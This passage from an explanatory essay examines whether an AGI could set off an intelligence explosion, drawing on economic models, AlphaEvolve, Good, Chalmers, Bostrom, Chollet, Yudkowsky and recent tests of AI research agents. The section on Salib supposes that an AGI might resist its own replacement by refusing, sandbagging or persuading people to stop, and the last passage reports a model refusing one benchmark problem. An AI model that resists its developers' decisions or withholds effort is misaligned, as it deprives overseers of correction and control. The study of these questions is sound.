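She would do better on many problems. A thousand years is 25 careers of 40 years each. She could learn all the mathematics she skipped at university and try thousands of designs that a more talented person would reject at a glance, including a few that would work. If she has a 1% chance each year of hitting on a particular idea, she is almost certain to find it. If her chance is one in a million each year, her total chance is only about 0.1%. And if the idea depends on a concept she cannot grasp, the extra centuries would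 not help her find it.

This arithmetic treats every year as a fresh attempt, which is generous to her. She might hold a mistaken belief for the whole thousand years, while a thousand different people with a year each probably wouldn't all share it. But people also get better with practice, and after three centuries she might not be mediocre any more. A trained network usually learns less from its own experience, because the numbers in it stay fixed while it works, but it can keep notes and its developers can train it again.

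Much also depends on whether she can recognize a good idea when she has one. Speed is easy to test, so she could make a lot of progress on faster systems by trial and error. It is much harder to tell which of fifty lines of research will matter in ten years, and thinking about the question for longer may only make her more confident.

So faster thinking can replace better thinking on many problems where the ideas are within reach and easy to test, but there is no reason to think it always can. The AGI is better placed than the mediocre researcher because, by definition, it matches skilled people. A successor a thousand times as fast would be like a good research group that had a thousand years to work for every calendar year, and it would share that group's blind spots.

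Many economic models of AI research leave out this difficulty. They combine all research effort into a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It implies, he argues, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates the two kinds of improvement.

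### A model with two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is the output AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run the AI researchers stay fixed.

Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability differs slightly from the everyday one between speed and quality. If a model starts to write better code with the same compute, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, because the model could already do the task. Capability increases only when a task moves from people to AI. The AGI's faster successor would therefore mainly improve efficiency.

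A small example shows how the two interact. Take 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 100 more. Call the AI labor X, the human labor L and the share of tasks AI can do a. If tasks can make up for each other to a moderate degree (an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.5), Tadepalli's formula for research output becomes

output = 1 ÷ (a²/X + (1 − a)²/L)

This holds as long as each AI task gets at least as much labor as each human task. Otherwise, people also work on the AI tasks, and output is X + L.

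| Situation | Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor, in researchers | Human researchers | Research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI ten times as efficient | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 364 |
| AI a hundred times as efficient | 50% | 10,000 | 100 | 396 |
| AI more capable | 90% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI ten times as efficient and more capable | 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,099 |

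Making AI ten times as efficient less than doubles the output. Another factor of ten adds less than a tenth, and no amount of efficiency can take the output past 400. By then AI finishes its half of the tasks almost instantly, so the output is limited by the 100 people who do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When productivity rises sharply in some activities, the ones that lag behind come to account for most of the total cost.

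Raising capability alone produces no gain in this example. AI can now do 90% of the tasks, but there is no more of it than before, so people and AI still add up to 200 researchers. The gain appears only when AI is both efficient enough to be plentiful and capable enough that few tasks have to wait for people.

A single round of improvement isn't an explosion, so Tadepalli also asks when the improvements keep accelerating. The answer is a pair of conditions, and both have to hold:

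- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in AI technology, and μ is the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the share of tasks left to people. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which was 0.5 in the example. When σ is higher, extra work on one task can more easily make up for too little on another, so the human tasks slow progress less and the capability condition is easier to meet.

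Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives what Tadepalli calls the returns. Efficiency returns of 1 mean that when the total research ever done doubles, AI becomes twice as efficient, which is just enough for the next doubling. For capability, the quantity that has to double is the ceiling, which was 400 in the example with half the tasks left to people. If both returns are above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips or people and, in the model, goes to infinity in finite time. If either is below 1, growth eventually slows down, however high the other is.

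### What the numbers say so far

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing two growth rates. AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the research staff of leading AI companies by about 2.4. This means each doubling of research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires at least 2 times.

The capability estimate takes more steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which the model holds fixed. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's own test tasks and infers that each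 doubling moves about 60% of the remaining human work to AI. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges that published evidence allows.

| | Main estimate | Middle of the simulated draws | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
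| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | | 49% |

Tadepalli states that the 49% is only the share of draws in which the model produces an explosion, not the probability of one, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. A firmer result is that efficiency is weaker than capability in 80% of draws. In 37% of all draws, separate from the 49%, capability grows fast enough for an explosion but efficiency doesn't.

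The evidence is also weakest for efficiency. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to a study of how much less computing open models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. That study alone would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another estimate counts only improvements that help networks of every size and finds a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which would put the returns at about 0.1 if used alone. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, more than learning everything else combined.

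The capability figure is less reliable than it looks. The estimate of how much work consists of long tasks depends on only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Many research projects take months. If the hardest parts of research are a few very long tasks, METR's collection could easily miss them.

Tadepalli acknowledges several limits of the model. It includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't slow progress. If an AI chose research directions better than any human could, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency on a task AI already does, although some forecasters expect this skill to drive an explosion. The model also assumes that people always do some share of the tasks, so it doesn't describe a company whose AI does all the research.

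That last omission matters for the AGI, which by definition can do nearly all AI research. Few tasks are left for people, so the capability condition is mostly no longer a constraint, and the remaining question is whether each gain in efficiency is enough to produce the next. Tadepalli finds this too close to call. An AGI that designs faster thinkers would be working on the right problem, but we could infer little from its first success about the returns to its tenth.

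### AlphaEvolve

AI has already made AI faster in at least one well-documented case. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve stores the results in a database and uses them when it prompts the models for more changes.

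One of the programs was part of the code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and a chip has to divide each multiplication into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks, which sped up that part of the code by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments instead of the weeks expert engineers would have needed.

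The gap between 23% and 1% is another example of the Baumol effect. The two figures imply that this code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. A 1% saving on a 90-day training run is about 22 hours. Google would need 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time.

The improvement did feed back into AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini. A later Gemini could finish training slightly sooner, or train slightly more in the same time. But the faster code didn't make the trained Gemini think faster or give it new abilities, and it didn't change how AlphaEvolve searches. AlphaEvolve came closer to producing a faster thinker when it sped up FlashAttention, a component of many language models, by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind didn't report how much faster a complete model ran.

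A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use of the system. The company's engineers now regularly use it to help design the next generation of its AI chips, which will include a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and also improved the model's quality. That speed-up is far larger than Gemini's 1%, though this may partly be because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. In 2025 the company said it expected AlphaEvolve to improve along with the language models it uses, but the 2026 announcement doesn't measure how much newer Gemini models have improved AlphaEvolve's ability to find speed-ups.

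## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

A 1% saving in training time is a long way from an explosion, but Good had a far more capable designer in mind. In two sentences of the 1965 paper, he went from defining an ultraintelligent machine to predicting an intelligence explosion. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone builds a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
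2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. The machine it designs is in turn a better designer, and so is each machine after that.
5. The gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too fast.
6. Nothing interrupts the process.
7. So machine intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers end the quotation before this condition, but *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a skeptical essay reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, includes it.

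Being able to design better machines than people can is slightly different from being able to design a machine better than oneself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, connects the two by pointing out that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine can design a better one than any people can design, it can therefore design one better than itself.

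The argument works only if surpassing people at design means designing things they never could. A pocket calculator far surpasses any person at multiplication, but a patient person could work out every product it gives. An ultraintelligent machine might likewise design in a week what people would have designed in ten years, and then reach the same limits people would have reached.

Good's argument doesn't apply to the AGI in the hypothetical case, because the AGI only matches skilled people. Since skilled people designed it, we can infer that it could design a system as good as itself, but not that it could design a better one. It could presumably make whatever improvements its human colleagues would have made next, and with enough copies it could make them sooner.

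In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) started from a less capable machine. He imagined building one with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was constructed, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

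### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers divides the rise in intelligence into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

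The hypothetical case assumes that AI exists. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make our children more intelligent. Copying a human brain into software may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of the brain isn't a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

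This strengthens the case for the AGI if a company built it by training a neural network. An opponent could still say that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit, or that the training method can't go past the human level. Chalmers finds this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit. But a network that learned mostly from human work might level off near the human level if it could not go beyond that work.

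Chalmers also stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so the AGI's faster successor isn't yet AI+. But a process could raise both at once. If every two years of thought produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's series.

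### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by assuming that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The table shows why by following three lines of machines, each starting with the same machine, on an imaginary scale that puts the human designers at 100.

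| Generation | Each machine 10% more intelligent than the last | Gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | Design ability doesn't improve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | 110 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 110 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 110 |

If we count a hundred times human intelligence as AI++, machines that each improve on the last by 10% get there in the 49th generation. If the gain instead halves with each generation, every machine is more intelligent than its designer and can build a more intelligent successor, but none reaches 122% of human intelligence. Thorstad and others think the real process would be closer to the second case.

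In the last column, greater intelligence brings no greater ability to build intelligence. Suppose a shortage of training data holds the machines back. The machine at 110 might understand the shortage better than its designers did and still be unable to do anything about it. Someone who had seen only the first machine could not tell which column applied.

Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible, and that a 10% increase in intelligence might even lead to an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. He argues that relatively small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to design the computer, he notes, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example shows that a small advantage can matter a great deal for some inventions, but not that the same advantage would carry over to designing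 a more intelligent designer.

The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments, and offers a second version that doesn't mention intelligence.

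The second version needs some ability, G, perhaps programming ability, that amplifies itself. If one system has twice as much G as another, the best system it can create must have at least twice as much G as the best the other can create. The argument also needs an ability that people care about, H, such as scientific reasoning, and enough of a connection that a large increase in G brings some increase in H. If G explodes, H then rises too. Chalmers doesn't assume that every valuable ability would rise with G. He finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

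Thinking speed fits this version badly. A successor that is identical to the AGI but ten times as fast can design only what the AGI could eventually have designed. Because Chalmers defines the capacity to create without a time limit, the successor's capacity is no greater than the AGI's.

### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's formula, from the book *Superintelligence*, does include time. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the reading group on the book, gives it as

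rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to produce progress. A successor's extra speed counts fully toward optimization power, because a system that thinks ten times as fast can put in up to ten times as much effort each month.

Suppose the system starts at an intelligence of 1, one unit of effort against one unit of recalcitrance adds 1 a year, and recalcitrance stays fixed at one unit. A human team that always puts in one unit of effort brings the system to 4 after three years. If the system does the work itself and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, it reaches about 20 in the same time.

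But if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in effort, and the system again reaches 4. If recalcitrance grows with the square of intelligence, the system reaches only about 2.6. Intelligence would become infinite in finite time only if the ratio of effort to recalcitrance grew faster than intelligence, for instance because each advance made the next one easier.

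Bostrom calls a rise from human level to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The formula permits all three, and nobody can say which to expect without estimating recalcitrance. According to a critical comment in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's main reasons to expect low recalcitrance are existing stocks of hardware and written material that a new AI could suddenly exploit. The commenter argues that each could give only a single boost, and that AI developers had probably used up much of them already. The case for a fast rise would then depend almost entirely on a huge increase in effort.

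### One mind against a civilization

No person of average ability could design an AGI alone, and probably no genius could either. So reaching the level of an average human, as Chalmers's first stage requires, would not by itself enable an AI to design its successor. François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a broader version of this argument in 2017. Yudkowsky replied to it almost passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

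Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain. Children who grow up in the wild don't develop human abilities, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. People with exceptionally high IQs don't solve the world's major problems. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve little more than an ordinary one. In his view, civilization produces AI, through the work of billions of people over thousands of years and their books, computers and mathematics. An individual AI could not build an AI greater than itself, just as no individual person could.

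Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that real-world problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible ones. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does well with any biased coin and only slightly worse than a 50–50 guess with a fair one. People are more general still, because they can also spot a repeating pattern of heads and tails.

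The dispute over exceptional people is harder to settle. Yudkowsky objected that we can learn little about machines from them, because human brains are all so similar. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. His objection removes a reason to think that more intelligent machines would achieve little, but it doesn't give us a reason to think they would achieve a lot.

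Yudkowsky's main example of a single system outdoing a civilization is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. This refutes the general claim that no single system can get much further than civilization has. But AI research is much less suited to this kind of rapid learning. The rules of Go let a program play millions of games and find out at once who won each one, whereas an AI researcher may have to wait months to find out whether a new design works.

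Chollet is also wrong to compare the AGI with all of civilization. The AGI starts with what civilization has already produced, including published research, code and chips, and its training has given it much of the culture that a child raised in the wild lacks. To build a successor, it needs only to match the research teams that built it, and those teams also relied on outside suppliers and centuries of mathematics. A company with enough chips could also run a million copies of the AGI.

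A million copies might still accomplish less than a million researchers. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their abilities inefficiently, presumably because they have to communicate through slow speech. Good had noted the same weakness in human committees and expected that machines could communicate closely enough to act as one. Copies of one AGI might work together better than people do, but they would probably all overlook the same things.

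Chollet also said that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, MIRI asks us to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but whose computers run at ordinary speed. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times. He thought that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed it up at most five times. These are guesses, but even a fraction of the 50-fold speedup would make brains a bottleneck, and the AGI's faster successor would be a step toward researchers who think that fast.

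So Chollet's argument gives good reason to doubt that one human-level mind could start an intelligence explosion by itself, but less reason to doubt that many copies of an AGI that can do skilled research could. The main remaining dispute is then whether training can produce such an AGI.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the source of progress

Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the 2008 debate. He thought that progress comes from a very large number of small innovations that spread through the whole economy, so no single AI could get far ahead by improving itself. The debate later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden takeoff.

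Yudkowsky (2013) developed his side further in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the question as one about returns on investment. He asks how much an AI gets back when it puts its intelligence into improving its intelligence. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, where the key number, k, was the average number of neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

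In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly because a small share of the neutrons come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the delay before a gain can produce further gains matters as much as the size of the gain. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the investor keeps reinvesting, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to start by improving its software and leave chip factories until later.

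He describes three possible outcomes:

- Intelligence fizzles out if k is below 1. Suppose that work w improves an AI only by the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work the improvement is 3 (in base 10). Adding this to the work raises the improvement to 3.0013, and after that it hardly changes.
- It burns steadily if k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.
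- It explodes if k is well above 1 and the gains feed back quickly.

Steady growth could still be fast. Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about where growth would happen and whether anyone could keep up with the leader.

Yudkowsky compares countries with species to show how much depends on sharing improvements. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because a country that is behind can easily adopt knowledge from abroad. Chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors, because the genes that improved our ancestors' brains didn't spread to them. AI projects that can easily use each other's improvements will tend to advance together, like countries, but one may pull ahead if their designs are incompatible or they keep their research secret.

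Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he thought the returns would be so large that a lead of a few days would be decisive. But he admitted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared ideas, and said this moved him somewhat toward Hanson's view.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about automated AI research in August and September 2025 (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could greatly help with AI research, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Such secrecy would favor Yudkowsky's scenario, but several interviewees expected commercial pressure to push companies to release the models anyway. Academics were more skeptical of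 explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample was small and partly self-selected, as 182 people received invitations.

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes mostly from human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that intelligence was not becoming drastically harder to improve. An AI would also apply each gain to its next round of research, which evolution couldn't do. He acknowledges that the fossil record is hard to quantify, and that evolving a brain almost certainly differs in difficulty from engineering one. The evidence counts against the possibility that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve as it increases, but we can't use it to estimate k for neural networks.

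Yudkowsky also used evolution to argue that Good set the starting point too high. Natural selection can't do computer science, yet it produced people after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. A designer can therefore produce something more intelligent than itself if it can run enough trials. But Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might need to be capable of real computer science before it could contribute much to its own improvement.

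He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster thinking. In his view, people whose brains ran faster would not be superintelligent, and humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons. By this reasoning, an AGI that found only ways to think faster would have found the less important kind of improvement.

### Would an AGI want a successor?

Even a system that could improve itself might not do so. Chalmers calls the possible obstacles "defeaters" and divides them into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a disaster or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or a desire to prevent them from being built. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen. For example, people might ban the research, or the machines might see that creating successors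 wasn't in their interests.

Good had raised the second possibility in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

People worry that a highly capable AI might have goals that conflict with theirs, and nobody knows how to rule this out. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AGI considering whether to build a more capable AI would have the same reason to worry, even if the new AI were an improved version of itself. Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as metaphors, meaning that an AI that pursues goals would act as if it had such attitudes.

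The AGI might try to give its successor its own goals. Suppose its developers trained it by rewarding it for making paper clips. It could train a successor with the same reward, but an AI doesn't always learn the goal its reward was supposed to teach. The AGI might have learned to value bending metal, while the successor might find that casting paper clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a failure from the AGI's point of view. The AGI couldn't simply copy its real goals across either, because they would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

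Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect keys and open chests in a virtual environment. They rewarded it only for opening chests, and keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves.

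According to Salib, an AI couldn't protect its goals by modifying itself in small steps and undoing any change it didn't like, because a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones. The AI would have to catch the change just before it happened, which would probably require a way to read the goals inside the network.

An AGI that only wants to think faster could run on faster hardware, which Salib concedes would be a relatively low-risk improvement. He still thinks this could produce new goals, because a much faster mind would face different choices in a world that had become slow by comparison. The risk also depends on how the AGI gets faster. Its goals should stay much the same if it rewrites the code that runs its network to produce the same answers sooner, but they might change if it trains a new network.

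Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved AI shares its goals. An AI that could ensure shared goals before it recognized the danger could improve itself without pausing. Salib expects most AIs to recognize the danger first, because that seems to take the least skill, and to solve the problem of goals last. He therefore predicts that, if it were up to the AIs, progress would level off for a time around the human level.

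An AGI may not get to decide whether its successor is built. In the hypothetical case, the AGI's owner can tell it to design a successor and can train one whether or not the AGI wants that. To stop this, the AGI would have to refuse, do poor work on purpose, or persuade people to stop. AI companies already give their current models research tasks while developing the next ones, and the models have not halted this work by refusing to do it. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because those models may lack the stable long-term goals it requires.

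Some people also expect AIs to choose self-improvement freely. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that more intelligence is useful but doubts that the original AI would get the benefit. An AI might also accept the risk if it expected a rival to build a more capable system anyway. People are doing much the same now, though Salib suggests that AIs might find it easier than people do to agree to stop.

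Chalmers considers the reply that it takes only one AI+ that greatly values creating more intelligent systems. He thinks this may be right if that system comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to block it.

The owners or a government might also stop the process. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not stop such research over safety concerns, because a foreign power might succeed first. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulators should set limits that trigger a response when a company crosses them, but almost all favored requiring more transparency.

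Whether anyone would halt the process depends mostly on goals and politics, but the other disputed premises depend on facts about research. An AGI can start the process only if it can find designs that skilled people have missed, or at least find the next ones sooner than they would. Its successors can keep it going only if they get better at finding good designs at least as fast as those designs get harder to find. If the research needs experiments that thinking cannot replace, even a willing and well-funded AGI would have to wait for them.

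## Whether an AGI could do original AI research

An AGI can do original AI research by definition, because matching skilled AI researchers is part of what makes it an AGI. A system that wrote excellent code but never had a useful new idea about AI would not be an AGI. The dispute is therefore over whether anyone can build an AGI, and whether the methods behind today's language models lead to one.

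Most skilled researchers never come up with anything as important as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They find smaller improvements and have many ideas that don't work. An AGI that did the same would meet the definition. But companies may well have systems that do most of a researcher's job long before they have an AGI, so it helps to know which parts of the job current systems can do.

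### The parts of research

Research on AI involves choosing a question, having an idea, designing a test, running it and judging the result. Before the AGI could propose a network that does less calculation for easy words, it had to decide that reducing wasted calculation was worth a few weeks' work, when it could have looked for better training data. After comparing its two small networks, it had to judge whether a small difference in accuracy was real or due to chance.

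Current systems are best at running tests. In July 2026 OpenAI showed how its model GPT-5.6 Sol had handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna. An OpenAI researcher says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that this might previously have occupied a team of senior researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September the company said it had an automated "research intern". The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

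Skeptics mostly doubt that an AGI could do the parts of research that go beyond steadily raising a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a researcher must also choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognize when an approach has failed and it is time to start over. Much of this falls under research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define in *TasteVal* as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

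Some researchers see coding and AI research as less separate skills. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected AI to progress gradually from helping programmers to making scientific discoveries. One of them, a scientist at a leading AI company, thought a model that is really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research.

### Two rejected papers

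Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on every part of a research project except choosing the question, using a method they call shadow evaluation. Two research teams had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made them public, so the agent couldn't find the answers online. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agent the central question of each paper. They then asked members of the original teams, who had already spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

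One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for chips, and web access.

The graders rejected both papers despite the agents' competent engineering, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The graders also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ones.

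The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed their first tests. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours after small experiments, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

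Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but less interesting. Neither agent tried something new, though both finished with more than half of their model budget left. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions.

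The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on an early conclusion. The details seem to fit the last two explanations better. One agent started with much the same ideas as the experts, so it didn't obviously lack creativity, but it couldn't tell a bad idea from a good idea it had tested badly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, and many good researchers would fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time. But the graders objected mainly to poor choices of data and experiments, which more time might not have fixed.

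Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software. Its paper again made no new contribution and relied on experiments too small to support firm conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a real dataset in which the data changed, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It also spent its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days, which was the opposite of the first agent's problem.

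OpenAI has a narrower test of research skill, based on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%). This is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but below the level at which OpenAI would consider the model highly capable of AI self-improvement.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the model because the test includes only bugs that researchers managed to fix, so people would score 100% by construction. Still, a researcher who gave up on a fifth of such bugs would need help from colleagues. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own model in July 2026, describing Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

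### Experiments on a fixed problem

The results look very different when someone else chooses the problem and a program can score the answer. TasteVal has eight such problems in AI research, including choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and keep them secret so models can't learn them in advance.

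The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt can use 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, had the same computing time and coding agent. They were also paid to study the relevant literature beforehand.

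At least two experts attempted each problem, and models were compared with the best human attempt. If that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the eight problems and refused the other. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

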